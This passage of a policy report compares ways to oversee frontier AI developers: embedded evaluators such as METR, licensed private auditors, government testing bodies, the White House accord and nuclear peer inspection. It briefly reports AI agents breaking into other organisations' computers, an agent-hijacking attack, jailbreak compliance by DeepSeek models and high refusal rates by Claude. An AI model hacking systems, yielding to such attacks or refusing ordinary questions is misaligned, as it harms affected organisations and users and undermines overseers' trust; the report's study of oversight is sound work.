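The subject probably explains much of the difference. An account of agents misbehaving embarrasses a company but gives its rivals little help in building better models. Evidence of danger from faster research is often also a trade secret, since rivals would want to know exactly how Anthropic uses AI to improve AI. Embedded evaluators will probably be able to publish much more about accidents and safeguards than about research speed.

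The redactions also weaken the argument for having only a few groups. If the evidence is ambiguous and the public can't see it, a second outside team should read it under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agrees with the first. That requires companies to give deep access to more than one group, though not to hundreds.

### Five conditions for embedding

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a member of METR's policy staff, all in a personal capacity. Many of the others run or work for organisations that evaluate AI, and might gain work if companies followed the letter's advice.

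The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard, as one example of suitable terms. It lists METR's Frontier Risk Report, SecureBio's principles and a Transluce evaluation on mental health among the standard's early uses, but says embedded evaluation needs far more work. The letter also sets out five minimum conditions, which the table compares with Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| What the letter asks for | What Anthropic and METR have | Does it meet the condition? |
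|---|---|---|
| Independence: the evaluator has full editorial control, no owner or significant other business in common with the developer, and no reward that depends on its findings | METR takes no money from Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot veto findings; METR does accept free model credits | Mostly |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree | Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to Hugging Face; METR has published its disagreements with the company | Mostly, if the other groups get similar access |
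| Transparency about methods, terms and evidence, with limited redactions and direct contact with the board | METR disclosed its access and the role of redacted evidence; Anthropic removed most of the best evidence | Only in part |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Donors fund METR, so it can afford to lose Anthropic's goodwill; it could still lose its access | Only in part |
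| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | METR's staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Yes, on paper |

The arrangement falls furthest short of the third condition, though Anthropic could reply that the letter allows redactions that protect "critical interests in intellectual property". Information that could speed up a competitor surely qualifies in some cases. But under the letter, the redaction process should also have a time limit, and White's reply to the committee gave no date for releasing anything. Since Anthropic judges for itself what counts as sensitive, an outsider can't tell whether it redacted only what it had to.

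### Friends, funders and former colleagues

The bank examiner comparison annoyed the blogger SE Gyges, who answers "No" in the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks that many METR staff would fail a similar test.

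Gyges also examines METR's financial ties to AI developers. METR takes no cash from them, but it accepts free credits worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, that was funded by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but concedes there is no proof.

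METR refuses donations from developers' employees and has a policy of reducing other conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. In May it found that Anthropic had not made its case, and in November it found that the company had plausibly passed a warning threshold. These findings are some evidence that METR's evaluators are not only trying to please their friends.

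Still, published criticism can't show what an assessor left out or softened. Disclosure tells readers that a conflict exists, but does not remove it. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked, studied or lived with the people who build them, so a stricter rule on personal ties would disqualify some of the best evaluators today. Applying such a rule to the staff on a particular assignment, and to their managers, would be more reasonable than applying it to a whole organisation. Bringing in assessors from other fields would help too, although a consultancy whose staff have few friends at Anthropic may have a business relationship with the company instead.

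Gyges's complaint about numbers is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees by its own count, and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks and addressed one main subject. That is enough work to study a question properly but far too little to monitor a company. Anthropic promises that embedded evaluators can verify its safety commitments and spot what it has missed. That will take many more people, unless the promise is scaled down to what six can do.

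### Access by permission

Anthropic can send METR's staff away, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. Gyges argues that the staff know this and will behave accordingly. METR's investigators admitted to a similar worry in their report on the Hugging Face attack.

Supporters can reply that a company would face public scrutiny if it ended the arrangement. Anthropic has announced its arrangement with METR, so journalists and politicians would ask what METR had been about to find. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, so it could explain what had happened without risking its funding. This protects METR better against sudden expulsion than against a slow loss of access, in which meetings get harder to arrange and documents arrive late, because few outsiders would notice. Making embedding a legal duty would address the problem more directly, and Anthropic's own plan for government support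 may partly address it.

For now, an embedded evaluator is closer to an invited inspector than to a regulator. It can investigate and publish its conclusions, but it can't stop a release or order a company to fix anything. This arrangement is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for regulation. The forum's letter likewise describes embedding as a complement to wider outside access and public transparency.

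### Employees who fear talking to assessors

Much of the value of working inside a company comes from talking to its staff, who know which documents matter and which official accounts are incomplete. Events at OpenAI in October 2026 gave employees a reason to be careful.

On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied in an open letter to the company's safety committees that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that communications about the firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been integral to the company until the previous week.

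Korbak said the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

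OpenAI disputes this. As Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but did not publicly say what the three had done.

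Nobody outside can tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and a company that couldn't enforce its confidentiality rules would be foolish to invite outsiders in. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to METR. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can easily stay safe by telling METR as little as possible.

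A formal embedding agreement could reduce this fear by stating what employees may discuss with evaluators and in what setting. In its letter, the forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but the letter's condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators. Employees who talk to them need the same protection because they could lose their jobs for upsetting the company, which is worse than an evaluator losing a client.

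## The case for a licensed market of private auditors

Even if embedding works well at Anthropic, somebody has to do the same work at every other frontier developer and repeat it as the models change. Some people think this will happen only if outside assessment becomes an industry, with many private firms competing for work under government supervision. They expect the prospect of profit to attract money and staff faster than donations or a government budget could, and competition to lead firms to better methods.

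### How a regulatory market would work

The theory dates from December 2019, when Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield first circulated *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). They proposed that governments should decide what regulation must achieve and let private firms compete to achieve it.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023; final version 2026) gives two reasons for this split. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them current. Industry has the skill, but the public did not elect it to make rules. For example, a 2021 document from ISO, the international standards body, offers statistical measures of bias in AI systems, although courts and legislatures normally decide what counts as discrimination.

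The paper uses biological weapons as an example of how the market would work. A government first announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. It then sets up an expert group to award the licences. The group judges whether each applicant's testing justifies "high confidence" that terrorists could not get serious help from a model, even by using the best known attacks. This standard is general, and each firm decides how to meet it.

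Developers choose a licensed firm, pay its fees, and can switch to another. The firm can impose requirements on its clients and can fine them if the government allows it. Hadfield and Clark therefore call these firms private regulators. The firms would have far more power than any AI assessor has today. The expert group keeps checking the firms' work and can suspend or revoke a licence.

In theory, the private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because any firm that misses the government's target loses its licence. A firm that finds a cheaper way to reach the target wins clients, so firms have a reason to invest in new methods. Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's safety and policy team leaving to start such a business. A firm could also hold licences in several countries, which would spare developers a separate inspection in each.

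Medical devices already have a similar system. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one private auditor checks a manufacturer against the rules of up to five countries, and officials audit the auditors. According to Clark and Hadfield, the number of manufacturers taking part grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditing organisations approved or on probation. They thought it was too early to say whether the audits worked.

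### When its authors expect it to fail

Hadfield and Clark warn that competing regulators could hardly survive if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI. Competition could also fail if one regulator came to dominate, if several colluded, or if clients found it too expensive to switch. Switching was the problem in England and Wales, where a 2007 law created a market for regulating lawyers. The market had nine approved regulators by 2019, but they barely competed because each oversaw a profession with its own training, and a solicitor could not easily become a barrister.

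Private regulators that depend on AI companies for income might help them cheat. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark want the government to check results and be willing to take licences away. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's 737 MAX as cases where official oversight was too weak. They concede that their model cannot create the political will to regulate, and that legislators may start dictating methods themselves after a serious accident.

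*Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator. It leaves open whether start-up regulators could survive without AI companies buying them.

The theory works best where governments can measure results. If a private regulator of self-driving cars is careless, that will eventually be clear from the accident figures. But nobody can wait for a biological attack to learn that a testing firm was careless, so the expert group has to judge the firm's methods. That takes much of the technical skill that governments are assumed to lack, and Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit experts. If the group can't tell good testing from bad, firms can win clients by being lenient as well as by charging less.

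### Why audit a whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, is the fullest recent plan for a private auditing industry. Its 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other groups that might gain work from it, though not every author endorses every claim. They want private auditors to assess AI companies and governments to oversee the auditors, partly because governments struggle to hire experts and keep pace with new models, and partly because they don't want any single institution to have too much power over AI.

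The paper's main argument for auditing whole companies rather than single models is that a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of its developer. An auditor might find a company's main chatbot safe and never see a riskier internal model. A week after the audit, the company might loosen the chatbot's filters or connect it to a new tool. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat might still help with it as part of a larger system that splits the task into many steps. A company might protect its public service but leave the model's files exposed on its training servers. Thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

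Auditors should look at a company's computing hardware and its management as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what they stood to gain from it, helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

No auditor can check everything, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

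| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Differences between what the documents describe and what staff do; other models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of incidents and decisions; staff across several departments | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment |
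| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, and any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; hardware that someone tampered with before delivery |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

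At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests, and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. An AAL-3 audit should catch most attempts to hide something. An AAL-4 audit should remain reliable even if the company is determined to cheat, and the paper compares it to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

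Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because assessors can already carry out audits at that level. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies nearest the state of the art, because mistakes at those companies could do more harm. AAL-2 audits need better ways to protect secrets and more standard methods, but no technical breakthrough. The two upper levels need new technology, and Brundage and colleagues thought even heavy investment might not make them possible before 2027.

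The paper predicted that AAL-2 audits would become feasible by mid-2026. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic included some of what an AAL-2 audit requires, but such an audit would also have to cover the company's safety and security practices more broadly.

### One security claim at each level

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer might claim that its weights are secure against well-funded criminals. The paper's descriptions of the levels suggest what an auditor could do with such a claim, though the paper doesn't work through this example.

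At AAL-1, the auditor would read the security policy, interview a few senior people and look for obvious gaps. Access to the model would hardly help, since its answers reveal almost nothing about who can copy its files. The auditor could report that the company had described a sensible system, but not that it worked.

An AAL-2 auditor would have months to compare the description with what people do. The team could check a sample of access records for people who opened the weights without approval, read the reports on past break-ins, and hire penetration testers, who attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. These checks should expose carelessness, such as a former employee's account that still works. They might miss a copy of the weights that the company had put in a customer's data centre, if that data centre wasn't in the sample.

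At AAL-3, the auditor would look for every copy of the weights and test every important protection directly. This work would continue for years. If the company moved the weights to new servers, its certificate would be invalid until the auditor had checked those servers. Criminals might still get in through an unknown flaw in software that the whole industry uses.

An AAL-4 auditor would also assume that the company might be lying. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reported a theft. A developer might want to hide a theft that had already happened, but it has strong reasons of its own to keep criminals away from its weights, so AAL-3 would probably satisfy most customers and insurers for this claim.

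The example also shows a weakness in the proposed minimum. An AAL-1 audit can produce useful evidence about whether a model gives dangerous answers, but very little about whether someone can steal the model. A company that advertised an "AAL-1 audit" without saying which claims it covered would mislead people. Auditors should state a level for each important claim, which fits the paper's requirement that reports set out their scope and assumptions.

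### What the industry would need to grow

Brundage and colleagues say the industry needs high standards, more auditors, more demand and better technology.

Under the proposal, a nonprofit body modelled on the US regulator of audit firms would set standards and "audit the auditors". It could withdraw an auditor's credentials, and government would approve its rules. Until it exists, companies, donors, investors and insurers would fund public reports on audit quality. One suggested measure is how often two auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

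The paper suggests recruiting more auditors from universities, where many researchers already have the technical skills and might welcome extra income. A lead auditor could also hire specialists in biology or security and take responsibility for the combined result. Auditors also need some legal protection, since a developer whose share price fell after a bad report might sue. But the paper argues against protection so broad that nobody is liable when an audited system hurts someone.

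Demand could come from insurers and government buyers, and eventually from a legal duty to have audits. An August 2026 article in Fortune argued that the proposed FRONTIER Act would turn independent verification into a field of its own. It said insurers have no trusted outside assessment on which to base cover for catastrophic AI risks. It also claimed that a lack of technical talent wasn't the obstacle, which is hard to reconcile with evaluators' trouble finding staff.

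The technical problem is proving that a company hasn't left something out. Someone can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and switching off a safety feature may leave little trace. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools that can detect such acts, and the paper recommends that companies, governments and donors fund their development.

### Would there be enough work?

The estimated prices suggest that the frontier market would be small. If six frontier developers each bought one AAL-2 audit a year for $1 million, they would spend $6 million in total, less than the $6.5 million in fixed costs of the twelve-specialist firm imagined earlier. If each instead bought an AAL-3 audit for, say, $4 million a year, the total of $24 million might support three such firms, enough for some competition. But nobody knows how to deliver an AAL-3 audit yet.

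Deeper audits would also make it harder to change auditors. AAL-3 calls for a lead auditor who stays for years and learns the company's systems thoroughly. A developer that switched would have to train a new team and show its secrets to more people, so it might not switch at all. Clark and Hadfield suggested requiring regulators to hand over their tests and results when a client leaves. That would help a successor get started, but it would not replace the previous auditor's years of experience inside the company.

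These problems are smaller outside the frontier, where many thousands of businesses use AI and a licensed market could grow quickly. But Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that other professions took decades to build the institutions that make independent evaluation credible. Supporters of the market may be right that it would grow larger than a handful of nonprofits, but they have less evidence that good frontier auditors would appear within a year or two.

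### Where AVERI and Fathom differ

Two nonprofits lead the campaign for private auditing. AVERI, Brundage's group, launched alongside the auditing paper, according to Fortune (2026). Fathom promotes what it calls independent verification organisations, a term that California's SB 813 also uses. The groups overlap, and Fathom's president, Bri Treece, co-wrote the auditing paper.

Both groups are nonprofits, and Fathom takes no money from corporations, but neither insists that auditors be nonprofits too. The auditing paper supports a mix of for-profit and nonprofit auditors, including law and accounting firms, overseen by a nonprofit body. It raises concerns about companies choosing and paying their own auditors, and calls for other ways to fund the work. Fathom has more faith in competition, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a "competitive marketplace" of licensed,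 expert-led organisations.

The two proposals differ more clearly on who sets the standards. In Fathom's model, the government decides what outcomes count as safe and the licensed organisations check whether AI systems achieve them. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors start with existing standards, including laws, industry practice and a company's own policies, and have experts fill the gaps. Auditors would choose their own measures and decide what counts as a pass.

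Fathom's approach gives elected governments more control, which was Hadfield and Clark's aim, but it can't begin until a government has written the standards. The AVERI approach can begin now, but a company with weak policies might pass an audit that mostly checks whether it follows them. It probably makes sense to audit companies against their existing promises first, then switch to public standards as governments write them.

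Fathom also departs from the original theory by making verification voluntary. Hadfield and Clark would require every developer to hire a private regulator. In Fathom's model, companies opt in to gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity". A voluntary scheme is easier to get through a legislature, but the most reckless developer can stay out. Customers may also be unable to put pressure on developers that put little emphasis on selling products, such as Safe Superintelligence.

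### Whom would the audits protect?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit in Washington, does not support rushing into such a market or accept that any outside check is better than none. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), CDT warned that a badly built system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, and "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

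The auditing paper gives some support to CDT's worry about neglected harms. Its list of risks includes emotional dependence on chatbots, psychosis linked to AI, and encouragement of self-harm. The paper finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, omit these harms, and that company policies and the European code cover them only in part. An auditor who checked a developer only against existing rules could therefore give it a clean report while its chatbot was harming vulnerable users.

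Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine these harms anyway. They checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. They say it covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or in which nobody suffered very significant harm. This test is reasonable for dramatic failures but less informative about discrimination, because someone whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never find out and so may never report it.

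The plan also covers only the companies that develop frontier models. Auditors would not examine an employer that built a biased hiring tool on one of those models, and the plan recommends separate assessments for such uses. A legislature that adopted only this plan would leave out many of the people CDT is concerned about.

The best answer to CDT may be that a licensed market can include different kinds of assessor. Fathom quotes Rumman Chowdhury as saying that selling the same product to under-18s instead of adults will "completely change the game" for an evaluator. Governments could license specialists in child safety or employment discrimination as well as experts on biological weapons. Hadfield and Clark imagine a regulator that would use jury-like panels of ordinary people to judge whether facial recognition treats different groups fairly. A few nonprofits that specialise in catastrophic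 risk are unlikely to provide that range. But specialists will appear only if the law requires their work or someone pays for it, so the government has to cover these harms in the outcomes it sets.

The risk of protecting companies more than people depends largely on what a company gets for passing an audit. "Legal clarity" does little harm if it means that customers know which standard applies, but if it means that an audited company can't easily be sued, the public could lose a legal remedy in exchange for an inspection it never saw. According to the auditing paper, a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off, and the case for a shield is strongest where a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not have prevented. A law that shielded companies only in such cases would meet much of CDT's objection. It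 would also give companies less reason to volunteer for audits, which is a good argument for making audits compulsory.

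## The case for government testing and the case for industry self-review

A government that can make companies accept an audit could also do the testing itself. Supporters of government testing don't want a private firm judging threats to national security, especially one paid by the company it is testing. The Trump administration has a small testing centre but instead relies mainly on a promise by six companies to check themselves.

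### Three public testing bodies

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that evaluates advanced models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American body's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British body's. The American body was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

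| Body | Money and staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | None; companies choose whether to give access |
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year; a small staff and no permanent director | None; it depends on voluntary agreements |
| European AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them in policy and research funding; about €9 million for outside technical help | Can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

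In 2025, the British and American bodies both tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use a web browser for a customer. OpenAI wrote that September that it had given the British institute unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, variants of the model with some protections removed, and the model's written reasoning. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards, some of which led to repairs. The American centre looked for ordinary security flaws and found two. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over its session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

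The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the EU's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. In 2025 the Commission joined Singapore, Britain and others in a trial of methods for testing AI agents. They ran tests in several languages to see whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out hacking tasks. They wanted to learn how to test agents consistently, so the results are weak evidence of whether any particular product is safe.

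### What a government knows that an auditor doesn't

Some tests require secrets that no private auditor can get. Much of what makes a nuclear weapon work is classified, so a company can't legally ask its own staff to write a realistic test on the subject. Anthropic therefore let the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, test Claude. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a classifier that distinguishes dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's homework.

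Cryptography is a more recent example. The Jerusalem Post article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on December 3, 2026, the White House and six AI companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A good private cryptographer could check the mathematics, but someone judging the threat would also want to know which government systems use the affected methods and what foreign intelligence services can already do.

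A public tester also has no client to lose, and it can examine products without being invited by their makers. In September 2025 the American centre published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with leading American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre needed no permission for these tests because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but it does need permission to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Google.

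### A tester with a political boss

The same comparison shows the main weakness of government testing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may well be sound, but readers in other countries have reason to wonder whether the centre would have published them if DeepSeek had won.

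American policy has also been unstable. President Trump abolished the previous administration's safety review in January 2025 and created a new one in June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model, which was cut to 30 after industry objected. The order let companies give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that companies didn't have to take part and that the government gained no power to block a launch. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks "are not enough". He wanted the government to be able to stop the release of models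 that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

Another voluntary framework followed in August, after a White House meeting with the leading companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the framework's contents private, which displeased smaller developers.

Meanwhile, the administration hired a director for the testing centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent. ABC News found that staff had been told to report informally to an office there.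 Critics fear that officials could now soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

A government testing centre could be short of money, and someone could soften its findings. More money would help a centre with a $10 million budget, but if its findings stay secret, nobody outside government can tell whether they have been softened. A law that fixed the director's term and required the centre to publish its results, with dangerous details removed, would solve much of this problem, but Congress would have to pass it.

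Governments also pay less than AI companies. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for a civil servant, and most American federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. An experienced researcher can earn several times as much at a frontier developer. Governments can still recruit people who want to do public service or work with classified material, as the British institute has shown. But they will probably struggle to keep enough of them to examine every important model and follow how each company uses its models internally.

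Voluntary access is the most serious weakness, because neither good pay nor political independence helps a tester who can't see the model. The EU has gone furthest towards fixing this. It has legal powers that Britain and the United States lack, and now needs enough skilled people to use them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon did not sign, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the lunch that day (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*).

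*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised. The original text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force.

| Layer | Its job | Date |
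|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by December 31 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31; no date for finishing an audit |
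| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by January 31 |

The layers are sensible, and large banks use similar ones. But a company that misses every deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law later. He also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

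The nearest thing to such a committee so far is the task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study risks. It also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But in early November, the administration hadn't said how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

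### Why the administration prefers self-policing

Trump mainly argues that outsiders can't test the models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He expects people to use the models mostly for good, and the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch those who don't. He has also said the country can't "stifle" a technology he considers bigger than the industrial revolution.

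A White House official made a similar point to Curi more bluntly, saying that the companies know the most about AI and understand what the government wants from them. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, and they are free to hold back their own models if they think the situation is so dire.

The companies have the most expertise, but Trump is wrong that outsiders can't get into the models. METR and SecureBio have both found important things in a few weeks when a company let them in. Prosecution after the fact is a reasonable answer to fraud, but a poor one to a biological attack or to an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

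Expertise inside a company also helps only if its managers listen. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's independent board committee is meant for this situation, but it would work only if the warnings reached it and its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

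The better argument for self-review is that it can start now. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the chamber's earlier AI proposals obsolete and called consensus "elusive". The accord produced commitments with dates attached in a little over nine weeks, a pace Congress would have struggled to match. Two of the signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

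### Musk's proposal to let rivals look

In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models. This would immediately solve the shortage of expertise, since the people who build competing models are among the best qualified to test a frontier model. Rivals would also be motivated to find faults. Curi reports that some people think the companies compete too fiercely for this to happen.

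Anthropic and OpenAI tried a modest version of industry self-review in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

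These results were useful, and neither company had to show the other an unreleased model or explain its training methods. A deeper review would involve the kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report to keep it from competitors. Two companies that regularly review each other may also learn to go easy on each other. Adding Chinese laboratories would make collusion less likely but would increase the security risk beyond what either government seems likely to accept.

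### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The strongest precedent for self-review comes from the American nuclear industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had caught much the same problem in time 18 months earlier, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

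Before the end of the year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Its inspection teams combine permanent staff with experienced people on loan from other plants. About every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching operators and maintenance crews work. The team compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the law requires.

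INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Keeping the rating from the public makes staff more willing to talk frankly about mistakes, but the other companies' chief executives do see it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president went through the ratings in front of them all. Executives who could tolerate a regulator's criticism hated to look incompetent in front of their peers.

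The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. Plant owners have a financial stake in each other's safety too, because federal law makes them all help pay if one plant has an accident whose damages exceed its own insurance. Each owner's share can be more than $100 million per reactor.

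The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up this system. It keeps inspectors at every plant, can shut a plant down, and has access to INPO's reports. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better once the commission had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO then told the owner's board and the rest of the industry how bad the management was, and the company's two top executives left.

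American reactors have become more reliable since INPO's founding. The average plant produced less than 60% of its possible output in 1980 and about 90% two decades later. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the commission also became stricter and owners had commercial reasons to avoid breakdowns. The system can also fail. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the government's inspectors had missed the damage.

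### How much of this AI companies have

| What helped INPO | AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every operator belongs | Six companies signed the accord; Amazon and the Chinese developers did not |
| Members had little reason to hide things from one another, since most sold electricity in separate regions | They compete for the same customers, staff and investors |
| A permanent inspectorate with common standards | None; the companies have until January 31 to put minimum internal standards in place |
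| Bad ratings raise insurance costs | No equivalent |
| An accident at one plant costs all the others money | An accident may bring stricter laws for everyone, but there is no shared bill |
| A regulator can shut a plant | No such power in the United States; the EU can restrict a model in its own market |

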